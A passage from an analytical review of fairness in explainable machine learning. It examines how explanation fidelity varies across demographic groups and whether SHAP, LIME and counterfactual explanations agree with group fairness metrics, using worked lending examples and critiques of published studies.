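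Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose two measures of uneven fidelity. The *gap from average* is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-explained group, which is 20 points for "a high income or a steady job". The *gap between groups* is the difference between two groups' fidelities, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two groups. For the same rule it is 40 points. They also prove that uneven errors distort demographic parity:

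$$\big(E[g \mid A] - E[g \mid B]\big) - \big(E[f \mid A] - E[f \mid B]\big) = E[g - f \mid A] - E[g - f \mid B]$$

The left side is the surrogate's approval gap minus the model's. The right side is the difference in average error between the groups, where an error counts as +1 if the surrogate approves someone the model refuses and −1 if it refuses someone the model approves. For the rule "a high income or a steady job", the errors average +5 points in group A and +45 in group B, and the difference of −40 points cancels P's real gap.

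Equal fidelity does not guarantee an accurate picture, because the direction of the errors also matters. The rule "a high income" matches P's decisions for 75% of each group, so it passes both tests. But its errors in group A are mostly refusals of people whom P approves, and its errors in group B are mostly approvals of people whom P refuses. The rule understates group A's approval rate by 20 points and overstates group B's by 20 points, so the 40-point gap disappears again. An auditor should calculate approval rates from the model's own decisions, which anyone fitting a surrogate already has, and use the surrogate only to look for the reason for a gap.

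### Searching for the group that a model refuses most

Auditors usually choose which groups to compare, so they can miss a disadvantaged group that nobody thought of. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, use readable trees to describe such groups. Their method, RUMIE, looks for the set of people $S$ with the highest discrimination score:

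$$\text{DScore}(S) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{not in } S) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{in } S)$$

This is the demographic parity gap between $S$ and everyone else. The number of possible combinations of attributes grows exponentially, so the software does not try them all:

1. It gives each person a probability of belonging to $S$, using a logistic regression on the attributes under study.
2. It adjusts the regression's weights to raise the expected score. It also pushes all but a few weights towards zero and keeps $S$ within a size range that the user chooses.
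3. It puts everyone with a probability of at least 0.5 into $S$.
4. It trains a decision tree to separate $S$ from everyone else, then prunes the tree as far as the size range allows.

Pruning changes the group's membership slightly and usually lowers its score a little, but it makes the description much easier to read. Most of the rival methods Bajaj and colleagues tested ran out of time on the Adult data when they had to consider combinations of four or more attributes, while RUMIE's running time barely changed.

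The groups that RUMIE found are weaker evidence of unfairness. On the Adult data, the tree split people only by whether they were married. The model predicted a high income for 44% of married people and 4% of unmarried people, a score of 0.40. Bajaj and colleagues call this solid evidence of unfairness, but the model may simply have learned the defect in how the data record married people's incomes. On the COMPAS data, where the score was 0.45, the favoured group was people over 25 with no more than three earlier offences, whom any sensible model of reoffending would favour.

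On the German credit data, the score was 0.22. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates by sex, because it rated 87% of one group of men as low risk, compared with 67% of people who were not male. But the men in that group also owned their homes and had short loans, so the comparison mixes sex with two ordinary credit criteria.

The invented example has the same problem. If RUMIE can use income, job and district, the highest-scoring group under model P is the 40 people whom P refuses, with a score of 1. Half of them have neither asset and would default. Bajaj and colleagues point out that other fairness metrics can replace demographic parity. Equal opportunity would work much better here, provided the lender had repayment labels for the people it refused. Among people who would repay, the highest-scoring group is the 20 northerners with exactly one asset, the same people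 the penalty harms.

### How large the fidelity gaps are in real data

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four data sets. They then explained both models with LIME, SHAP, a generalised additive model and a small decision tree, generally without giving the protected attribute to any of them. The table shows the largest gap between groups, in percentage points, for LIME and for the two global surrogates:

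| Data set | What the model predicts | Groups compared | LIME | Global surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | Death in the unit | Two sexes | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Recidivism | Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Overall fidelity was above 85%, so the average would have revealed little about the larger gaps between groups. The largest was in LIME's explanations of the neural network on the law school data, where fidelity for one racial group was 21.4 points below average. The study's introduction reports gaps of up to 7% between groups, as does MIT News' *In bias we trust?* for racial groups in the law school data. That figure fits the global surrogates, but LIME's largest gap was about three times as big.

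The group with the worst explanations is not always the one people expect to be disadvantaged. On the Adult data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and its fidelity for the worse-explained sex was 6.9 points below average. The worse-explained group must be men, because both figures can be true only if that group makes up about two-thirds of the data.

SHAP had no gaps across groups when it used every feature, as its additivity guarantees. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to a subset of the features, and LIME's gaps grew as its explanations became shorter. This matters because people are most likely to read short explanations.

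Balagopalan and colleagues tried two ways to narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. For LIME, they refitted each local model with extra weight on the cases it had first got wrong. This narrowed the AUC gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets, but the improvement was statistically significant only on Adult, and only at the lenient 10% level. For decision trees, they duplicated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This made little difference on most data sets and widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive care data.

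Making the underlying model fairer had mixed effects on the fidelity gap between groups. On the law school data, retraining the neural network reduced its demographic parity gap from 14% to 9%, and the decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. Measured by AUC, however, the tree's gap rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Reports that a surrogate is equally faithful to all groups should therefore state which measure was used.

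To estimate the possible harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a neural network's prediction and an explanation of it. They held average fidelity at 85% and varied the gap from that average between 0 and 15 points. They took the officer's chances of deciding correctly from earlier experiments on a different task. Larger fidelity gaps produced larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. They estimate that the uneven explanations would lead to wrong decisions for over 200 of the more than 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist, told MIT News that the difference in decision quality is about one percentage point and that such differences can add up. No real officers took part, so the simulation is only a rough guide to the size of the harm.

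### Why some groups get worse explanations

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared groups on fidelity, stability (whether similar people get similar explanations), consistency (whether the same person gets the same explanation twice) and sparsity (how few features an explanation uses). They applied six explanation methods to a logistic regression and a neural network on the German credit data, the COMPAS data and data on student performance. Most of the 162 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between groups, but 30 did. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real.

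Differences were most common in sparsity and in one measure of fidelity, each appearing in 11 of 36 comparisons. A difference in sparsity is not necessarily a fault, because a model may actually use more features for one group than for another.

Dai and colleagues' results for SHAP seem to contradict those of Balagopalan and colleagues. SHAP had significant fidelity gaps in four of nine tests, more than any other method, while LIME had one. The results differ because the two papers define fidelity differently. Balagopalan and colleagues check whether the explanation reproduces the model's output, which SHAP does by design when it uses all the features. In most of their fidelity tests, Dai and colleagues take the five features that an explanation ranks highest, make small random changes to all the others, and measure how much the output changes. A large change means that the explanation missed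 something important. SHAP values can add up to the model's output even when they rank the wrong features highest.

In 2024, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to test four possible causes of LIME's fidelity gaps:

- When the disadvantaged group had too few training records, the gap between groups reached at most 1.6 points.
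- Leaving out a feature that affects the outcome also produced a gap of at most 1.6 points.
- When the training records did not cover the disadvantaged group's full range of values, the gap reached 4.5 points.
- When a feature had a different relationship with the outcome in each group, the gap reached 27.6 points.

The small effect of group size may explain why balancing the groups helped Balagopalan and colleagues so little. The 27.6-point gap occurred in a neural network that did not receive the protected attribute, and the gap was 5.9 points when the attribute was included. A likely reason is that the network without it had to infer each person's group from other features, which can make its output change too abruptly for LIME's linear model to approximate. But on the Adult data, Mhasawade and colleagues found a slightly larger gap for a neural network that included sex (7.8 points) than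 for one that left it out (6.7).

Researchers have since found similar gaps in explanations of language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six influence methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six methods could produce significant gender gaps in faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The gaps remained when the models' training data were unbiased, so Dhaini and colleagues mainly blame the explanation methods.

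*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations written by language models and finds a different mechanism. Certain feature values trigger errors regardless of group, but those values are more common in some groups. The same thing happens in the invented example. The surrogate "a high income or a steady job" is wrong about every northerner with exactly one asset, and most of those northerners belong to group B.

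*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a rough test for written explanations that needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor asks the language model to justify both its decision and the opposite one, then measures how much the two texts differ. If the texts are nearly the same for one group but not for another, the explanations for the first group have less to do with the decision.

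### Should lenders and courts use readable models instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing complex models with readable ones when the stakes are high, mainly because any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that reproduced the model perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and a judge cannot tell which one. Differences in fidelity between groups strengthen this argument, since the errors may fall mainly on one group.

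Rudin also warns that an explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons, and cites ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The race term in the linear model could have been compensating for nonlinear effects that a linear model cannot fit. Tan and colleagues' evidence of missing features supports this doubt. Rudin's objection concerns only direct discrimination, however, and COMPAS could still discriminate indirectly through defendants' criminal records. Researchers have also deliberately produced post hoc explanations that made unfair models look fair.

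Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, simple, readable models are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the data are well-prepared tables of meaningful features. A list of three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If 1% of those entries contained typing errors, nearly three-quarters of defendants would have at least one mistake on their form, and two identical defendants could get different scores.

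Rudin defines an explanation as an imitation of the model, so the claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to imitations. The statement "Had you had a steady job, you would have got the loan" does not imitate the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin's advice is also aimed at people who can choose which model to use, whereas a regulator or journalist investigating a company has to study the model the company already uses.

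Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that approximations can be useful, as simplified models are in science. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. In another, radiologists working with AI found lung lesions more accurately when the software highlighted parts of the X-ray. But an average improvement does not show that explanations help equally with every group of patients. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that explanations can be biased. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends keeping such explanations, with clear limits and systematic testing. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would be a sensible part of that testing.

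A readable model can also discriminate, as models D and P both do. Rudin argues that bias is easier to find and debate in a readable model. This is certainly true of D but less so of P, because P penalizes a proxy. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS has a similar weakness because it relies on criminal records, which have measurement bias.

Simplifying a model can even create unfairness, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove. In their setting, an applicant's merit depends only on yes-or-no features and never on group membership, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high merit. A simple rule ignores some features, lumps together everyone who matches on the rest, and gives them all the average merit of that set. The decision maker then accepts the applicants with the highest scores. If the rule lumps together people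 of different merit, two things follow:

- Some more complex rule is at least as good at every acceptance rate, and strictly better at some rate, both in the average merit of the people it accepts and in the share who come from the disadvantaged group.
- Adding group membership to a simple rule that ignored it raises the average merit of those accepted but lowers the disadvantaged group's share.

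Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the first result by showing that, in at least one set, it is always possible to separate either disadvantaged applicants of above-average merit or advantaged applicants of below-average merit from the rest. This separation improves the rule on both counts.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the problem using the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose that, among applicants with the same grades, 60% of advantaged students and 30% of disadvantaged students wrote strong essays. Disadvantaged students with strong essays can no longer show them to the college. If the college wants the best students, it also gains a reason to favour the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in US policies that stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One large field experiment found that racial gaps in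 callbacks for job applicants grew after these policies took effect.

The theorem covers only simplification that discards information. Model P is readable and uses all three features, so its unfairness has a different source. The theorem also shows only that a better rule exists, and that rule may be hard to find and too complicated for outsiders to check. Rudin's recommendation seems right for decisions about loans and bail, where the data usually come in tables and readable models often perform as well as complex ones. But a lender that follows the recommendation should not shorten the model by dropping the features that disadvantaged applicants could use to show they would repay.

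## Whether explanations agree with fairness metrics

An auditor can calculate the gap in approval rates between groups from a model's decisions alone. If explanations reliably agreed with such fairness metrics, an explanation that assigned no influence to race or sex would be good evidence that the model treats the groups equally. Most attempts to link explanations to fairness metrics have relied on the influence of the protected attribute alone.

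### The claim that biased models have biased explanations

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, treat their title as a hypothesis and restate three group metrics as conditions on the protected attribute's SHAP values:

- Demographic parity becomes the condition that these values are close to zero, which they check with the mean absolute value.
- Equal opportunity becomes the condition that the values have similar distributions in each group, among people who merit the favourable decision.
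- Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who do not merit it.

They compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other's. To see how large a distance arises by chance, they shuffle the race labels in the data and recalculate it.

They tested the method on COMPAS. They had no access to the software, so they trained a model to imitate its scores, with race among the features. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 after shuffling, and being African American made a favourable score less likely. The distance between the races was 0.100 among people who did not reoffend and 0.110 among those who did, compared with 0.012 and 0.010 after shuffling.

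These results show that the imitation uses race. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis applies here too, because race may stand in for features that COMPAS uses but the public data lack. The study also has no fair model for comparison, so it can't show that unbiased models have unbiased explanations.

Translating fairness metrics into conditions on SHAP values loses information. In model D, group membership has a SHAP value of +0.5 for everyone in group A and −0.5 for everyone in group B, whether or not they would repay. The distance between the groups is therefore 1.0 both among people who would repay and among people who would default, even though D refuses every defaulter in both groups. In any linear model with two groups, all three conditions hold exactly when the protected attribute's coefficient is zero, so metrics that often conflict in real data become a single test. The two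 COMPAS distances, 0.100 and 0.110, are almost the same, as one would expect if race added a nearly constant amount to each person's score.

Jain and colleagues also use SHAP values to decide whose predictions to correct. A standard correction picks people at random and replaces their predictions with their group's average, until a combined cost of false positives and false negatives is about equal across groups. They instead pick the people whose race seems to have helped or harmed them most. They report that group fairness is about as good as with random selection. But in their figures, the sum of the two costs differed between the races by 0.031 before any correction, by 0.010 after random selection and by 0.040 after their method.

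### Why low influence does not mean equal treatment

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and sorted what they say about explanations into seven claims:

1. Explanations help to achieve fairness, in some unspecified sense.
2. They let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion.
3. They let people find the sources of unfairness.
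4. They let people reduce unfairness.
5. They inform people's judgements about whether a model is fair.
6. They make people see decisions as fairer.
7. They let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

Deck and colleagues found that many of the articles were vague, gave no ethical basis for their idea of fairness, or overstated what the methods can do. Jain and colleagues make the second claim, but Deck and colleagues reply that low influence of the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

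In the altered town, where district and group coincide, models D and P get the same result on every group metric, yet group membership has an influence of ±0.5 in D and none in P. Therefore, no rule based only on this influence can give the right answer for both.

Low influence is not sufficient because other features can act as proxies for group membership. In the original town, model P gives group membership no influence but still approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Mougan and colleagues prove that Jain and colleagues' test for demographic parity is exactly right for a linear model whose features are independent of each other, so that none is a proxy for group membership.

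The conditional version of SHAP gives group membership some influence in model P, but Mougan and colleagues construct a case in which it also fails. A feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. People with −1 or 1 form one group, people with −2 or 2 form the other, and the model's output is the feature itself. The feature averages zero in both groups, so learning someone's group does not change the expected output, and conditional SHAP gives group membership a value of zero. But a cut-off of 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

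Low influence is not necessary because groups can differ in how many of their members merit approval. Suppose another lender looks only at savings, and everyone with any savings would repay:

| Savings | Points | Would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | Yes | 20 | 5 |
| Some | 1 | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| None | 0 | No | 10 | 20 |

A lender that approves everyone with at least 1 point makes no mistakes, and approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B. Without using group membership, the lender can achieve demographic parity only by approving everyone, approving nobody or deciding some cases at random. If it uses group membership, it can give members of group B an extra point and raise the cut-off to 2. It then approves 20 people from each group, so parity holds exactly, but group membership has a SHAP value of +0.5 or −0.5 for every applicant. Jain and colleagues' test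 would wrongly indicate that this model violates parity and that the first model satisfies it.

With the extra point, the lender now refuses ten people in group A who would repay, so it violates equal opportunity, which the first model satisfied. Whether the extra point is fair depends partly on why group B has less savings, and neither the metric nor the explanation contains that information. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same mechanism in trained models. Training a model to do well on outcome metrics made its decision process favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the other group's advantage in the data.

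SHAP values are additive, so explanations and metrics agree exactly if the auditor adds up the signed influences of all the features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues build on this by defining a fairness metric as the difference between two Shapley values, one per group, and splitting each value among the features. Their split can also help an auditor decide what to change. If income raises approval rates in both groups but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both groups' rates. If marital status helps men and harms women, reducing its role narrows the gap while raising women's approval rate.

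Some evidence also suggests that procedural and outcome fairness can improve together. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a measure of procedural fairness based on influence scores and tests it on one synthetic and eight real data sets. Two ways of reducing the role of the features it identified as unfair also improved outcome fairness, but slightly reduced performance.

### LIME, SHAP and DiCE on census data

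Papanikou and colleagues compared metrics with explanations on a larger scale. They trained random forests to predict high incomes from the Adult data and from 2023 census data on 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. They explained samples of 100 predictions per group (50 in Louisiana) with LIME, SHAP and DiCE. They set DiCE to generate one counterfactual per person and let it change any feature.

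In the table below, the prediction gap is the difference in the share of favourable predictions between men and women, or between White and Black people. The LIME and SHAP columns show how much more the attribute helped men or White people on average, among people with favourable predictions. The DiCE column shows how many percentage points more often counterfactuals changed the attribute for women or Black people than for men or White people. The last column shows how much the prediction gap fell when Papanikou and colleagues deleted the attribute and retrained the forest.

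| Data and attribute | Prediction gap | LIME | SHAP | DiCE | Fall in gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 | 0.013 |
| California, sex | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 | 0.044 |
| Louisiana, sex | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 | 0.127 |
| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 | −0.003 |
| California, race | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 52 | 0.013 |
| Louisiana, race | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 | 0.106 |

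Explanations and fairness metrics usually agree on which group is disadvantaged. All three methods show sex counting against women in all three data sets. In an additional test on COMPAS, where men received fewer favourable predictions than women, LIME and SHAP showed sex counting against men. Papanikou and colleagues conclude that where outcome metrics reveal unfairness, explanations show similar signs of it.

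The sizes agree less well. For sex, only LIME ranks the three data sets in the same order as the prediction gap. SHAP ranks Adult last, and DiCE ranks it first. A random ordering of three data sets would match one time in six, so LIME's match is weak evidence of agreement.

The methods' results differ most on race in the Adult data. LIME's results suggest that race hardly matters. SHAP's negative figure suggests that, among people with favourable predictions, race helped Black people more than White people. DiCE changed the race of Black people far more often than that of White people. But deleting race left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that LIME was the most accurate about direct discrimination and that the gap came from other features. DiCE may have changed race simply because it produced records typical of high earners, most of whom are White.

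SHAP agrees better with the last column. Across the six rows, the larger the SHAP difference, the more the gap fell after deletion, apart from one tie. LIME's figures do not follow this pattern, mainly because LIME gave sex a large influence in the Adult data, where deleting sex closed only 1.3 points of the gap. Six cases can't establish a rule, and retraining changes the rest of the model too. Still, the pattern fits Deck and colleagues' argument that the influence of a protected attribute is evidence about direct discrimination but does not capture disadvantage that arises through proxies.

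Influence scores were also poor at distinguishing between metrics. To match equal opportunity, Papanikou and colleagues averaged the influences over people whom the model correctly predicted to be high earners. In California, the gap between the sexes was 10.8 points for all favourable predictions but 4.0 points among actual high earners. LIME's figures were nearly identical, at 0.116 and 0.117, so they did not show that the model came much closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity.

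The study also tested only unfair models, a limitation that more data of the same kind would not fix. Of the 18 gaps that Papanikou and colleagues report for the three census data sets, 17 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore show that explanations can flag an unfair model, but not how often they would flag a fair one.

### Checking the burden figures

Papanikou and colleagues also calculated burden from the DiCE counterfactuals, as the average distance between a person's record and the altered one. The table gives the figures for people with unfavourable predictions, first together and then split by whether the prediction was wrong or right:

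| Data | Groups | All | Wrong predictions | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men / women | 3.91 / 5.11 | 2.03 / 3.56 | 3.75 / 5.24 |
| Adult | White / Black | 4.05 / 5.62 | 2.29 / 3.08 | 4.08 / 5.04 |
| California | Men / women | 3.53 / 3.91 | 3.31 / 3.34 | 3.53 / 4.03 |
| California | White / Black | 3.31 / 4.01 | 2.90 / 22.98 | 3.51 / 4.16 |
| Louisiana | Men / women | 4.14 / 4.34 | 3.62 / 3.20 | 20.64 / 5.42 |
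| Louisiana | White / Black | 3.98 / 5.18 | 2.88 / 3.40 | 4.00 / 4.66 |

Their summary says that women and Black people consistently have the larger burden, which is true in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions are the last two columns for Louisiana, where men have the larger burden.

Two of the figures are probably misprints. The 20.64 for men in Louisiana is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.14 for all men with unfavourable predictions, since most of those predictions were right. The 22.98 for Black people in California may be 2.98 with an extra digit, which would make it almost equal to the figure for White people.

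The averages in the table are also imprecise. Every unfavourable prediction is either wrong or right, so a group's overall average should lie between its averages for wrong and right predictions. For Black people in the Adult data, the overall average is 5.62, above both of the others (3.08 and 5.04). The same thing happens for men in the Adult data and Black people in Louisiana. The likely reason is that Papanikou and colleagues drew a separate sample for each column. If separate samples can differ by half a unit, the differences between men and women in California (0.38) and Louisiana (0.20) may be due to chance.

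Even if the figures are correct, a larger gap in predictions between the sexes does not always come with a larger difference in burden. Louisiana has the largest prediction gap and the smallest difference in burden. The two measures can disagree because burden does not reflect how many people the model turns down.

### What happened when they deleted sex

Deleting the sex feature and retraining the forests reduced the prediction gap between men and women by about 8% in the Adult data, 41% in California and 50% in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by about one to three percentage points.

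The features available in each data set probably explain much of the difference. In the Adult data, the advantage that sex had given men shifted to its close substitutes, marital status and family relationship. One relationship category is "husband", which reveals a person's sex. The California and Louisiana data have no relationship feature, and in those data sets sex correlates mainly with occupation.

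Studies disagree about whether marital status favours men. On the Adult data, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that marital status worked against men, while age and weekly hours worked against women. The two studies define a feature's contribution differently, so an auditor who wants to name the feature behind a gap should check whether another method gives the same answer.

Deleting sex or race affected the other metrics unevenly. In California, deleting sex reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 4.0 points to 0.1. The forest then satisfied equal opportunity almost exactly but still missed demographic parity by 6.4 points. In the Adult data, deleting race reduced the gap in true positive rates from 11.2 points to 1.6 but raised the gap in false positive rates from 2.5 points to 4.2.

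### What a perturbation test can show

To check whether people can trust the explanations, Papanikou and colleagues ran a perturbation test on data for 500 people. They ranked the features by influence, replaced them one at a time with their average values, starting with the most influential, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. LIME, SHAP and DiCE did better than a random ranking, and LIME and SHAP did best. Papanikou and colleagues conclude that people can trust the explanations to some extent.

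The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the features near the top of each ranking matter to the model. It does not check whether a feature helps or harms a given group. LIME and SHAP both passed the test on the Adult data, although their figures for sex differed by a factor of nine and their figures for race had different signs. The test also averages over everyone, so it could miss explanations that are much worse for one group.

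Replacing a feature with its average causes further problems. If the data code women as 0 and men as 1, the average is a fraction that describes nobody, and the forest's output for such a record may not mean much. When the test replaces sex but leaves "husband" in the record, the output may barely change, even if the model relies heavily on the information the two features share.

### When a correction creates a new penalty

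Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call the shift of influence onto proxies *induced discrimination*. They define it as a change in the influence of an unprotected feature that is associated with the protected attribute, compared with a decision process that does not discriminate. In their example, some loan officers set an interest rate of

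$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's salary and $z$ is a number for race, positive for White applicants. A postcode score $x_2$ has a correlation of $r$ with race and played no part in the officers' decisions. If the lender deletes race and fits a linear model to the same rates, the result is

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

The model now charges people more for living in certain areas, which none of the officers did.

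We can do the same with model D. Suppose the lender fits a linear model to D's scores for the 80 applicants without using group membership. In the north, 90% of applicants belong to group B, compared with 10% in the south, so the best fit is

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{job} - 0.8 \times \text{north district} - 0.1$$

With a cut-off of 1.4, this new model makes the same decisions as model P. That cut-off would leave all of model D's decisions unchanged. Deleting the protected attribute has turned direct discrimination into indirect discrimination and narrowed the approval gap from 50 points to 40.

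Grabowicz and colleagues propose keeping the attribute during training and averaging it out afterwards:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_g P(G = g)\, f(x, g)$$

Because the full model can assign the penalty to group membership, it need not assign it to the district. For model D, the average is 2 × income + 2 × job − 0.5, and with the cut-off at 1.4 the lender approves 75% of each group with no mistakes. However, the method does not correct discrimination that was already indirect. It would return model P unchanged, since P does not use group membership. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting tainted features separately before training the final model. For example, if discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, the lender should first estimate what those salaries would otherwise have been. This requires someone to decide which features are tainted.

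They compared their method with existing fair-learning methods, using logistic regression. In one simulation, they gradually increased the correlation between the protected attribute and a feature that had no effect on the outcome. As the correlation rose, models trained under a fairness constraint relied more on this irrelevant feature. The models used it as a proxy for group membership, which let them meet the constraint while still predicting accurately from the relevant feature. Two other methods, reweighting the data and adjusting predictions after training, used the protected attribute directly.

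On the COMPAS, German credit and Adult datasets, most existing methods achieved smaller gaps between groups in favourable predictions than Grabowicz and colleagues' method. But those methods either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most correlated with it, and they were much less accurate. For COMPAS, Grabowicz and colleagues had first made the racial bias worse by removing 500 African Americans who did not reoffend.

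Calling all these changes "discrimination" is debatable. In the simulation with the irrelevant feature, the fair-learning methods used that feature to offset a difference between the groups, much like the extra point for group B in the savings example. Someone who thinks demographic parity is the right goal would call that a correction. But the experiments show that a model with a small gap in outcomes can still use a feature that has nothing to do with the decision, and an auditor would discover this only by looking at the influences.

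### Equal outcomes, different reasoning

A model can also pass an outcome metric because several differences between groups cancel out. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, proposes measuring what fraction of the differences in influence disappears when we add them with their signs. In the earlier example of a lender that penalises northerners and gives an equal bonus to credit union members, all of whom live in the north, the fraction would be 100%. The study uses this fraction only as a diagnostic, because a low fraction is a good sign only if the differences are also small.

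In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard look for such hidden differences in credit decisions by comparing pairs of people:

1. An expert lists the features that may legitimately affect a loan, such as income and debt. The list excludes likely proxies, such as postcode.
2. For each person, the software finds the most similar member of the other group on those features, among people with the same true label.
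3. It calculates influence scores for both people with Integrated Gradients. The comparison point is the same for both: the average record of people with the first person's group and label.
4. It scales each person's list of influences to length 1 and measures the distance between the two lists.

If $g$ and $\tilde{g}$ are the scaled lists and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the score is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde{g} \rVert = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

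The measure is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Popoola and Sheppard are most concerned about pairs who get the same prediction for different reasons, which they call "Regime B".

They trained neural networks on 10,000 synthetic records, the German credit data, the Adult data and US mortgage records from 2024. The protected attribute was gender in German credit and Adult, and race (White or not) in the mortgage data. They compared ordinary training with five existing fairness methods and with their own, which penalises the network for inconsistent explanations as well as for errors and for violations of equalized odds:

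| Data | Training | Equalized odds gap | Average score | Same prediction, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Ordinary | 0.210 | 0.559 | 68% |
| German credit | Their method | 0.018 | 0.208 | 17% |
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.124 | 0.478 | 68% |
| Adult | Their method | 0.062 | 0.083 | 1% |
| Mortgages | Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.360 | 51% |
| Mortgages | Their method | 0.008 | 0.159 | 1% |
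| Synthetic | Ordinary | 0.049 | 0.293 | 39% |
| Synthetic | Their method | 0.019 | 0.275 | 30% |

The discussion of the results gives the mortgage score for their method as 0.26 instead of 0.159.

The mortgage data provide their best example. The ordinary network nearly satisfies equalized odds, with a gap of 0.6 points, yet about half of the people get the same prediction as their counterpart for different reasons. But the network hardly makes any mistakes, with an AUC of 0.998, so its error rates could not differ much between groups. US mortgage records also contain lenders' decisions rather than repayments, so a network that copied a prejudiced lender exactly would satisfy equalized odds.

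In the German credit data, the other methods did not produce fair outcomes. Their equalized odds gaps ranged from 0.135 to 0.339, so these networks are not evidence that fair outcomes conceal unfair reasoning. The Adult data provide better evidence, because one existing method cut the gap from 0.124 to 0.048 while the share of people in Regime B rose from 68% to 93%.

Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, because penalising only inconsistent explanations reduced the equalized odds gap in the German credit data to exactly zero. But the gap could also be zero because the network approved everyone. In these data, 70% of people are good risks, so approving everyone gives an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.8235, exactly the score they report. In the same experiment, training only for equalized odds increased the gap from 0.26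 to 0.35, so we can learn little from it about how fair outcomes affect a model's reasoning.

The measure can wrongly suggest unfairness. A model that treats the groups identically can still get a score above zero, because the two people in a pair differ. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this but say that the quality of the match limits the effect. Even a close match does not always limit it. Suppose a model uses only income and gives it the same weight for everyone. An applicant earns \$60,990, the closest match in the other group earns \$61,010, and the comparison point is \$61,000. The lower income has a tiny negative influence and the higher income has a tiny positive one. After scaling, these become −1 and +1, so the pair gets the maximum score of 1.

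The synthetic data suggest that such false alarms are common. The true labels in these data depend only on legitimate features, which are unrelated to group membership, and the ordinary network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly. The measure still put 39% of people in Regime B, and most of these cases probably don't involve discrimination.

### Is different reasoning unfair?

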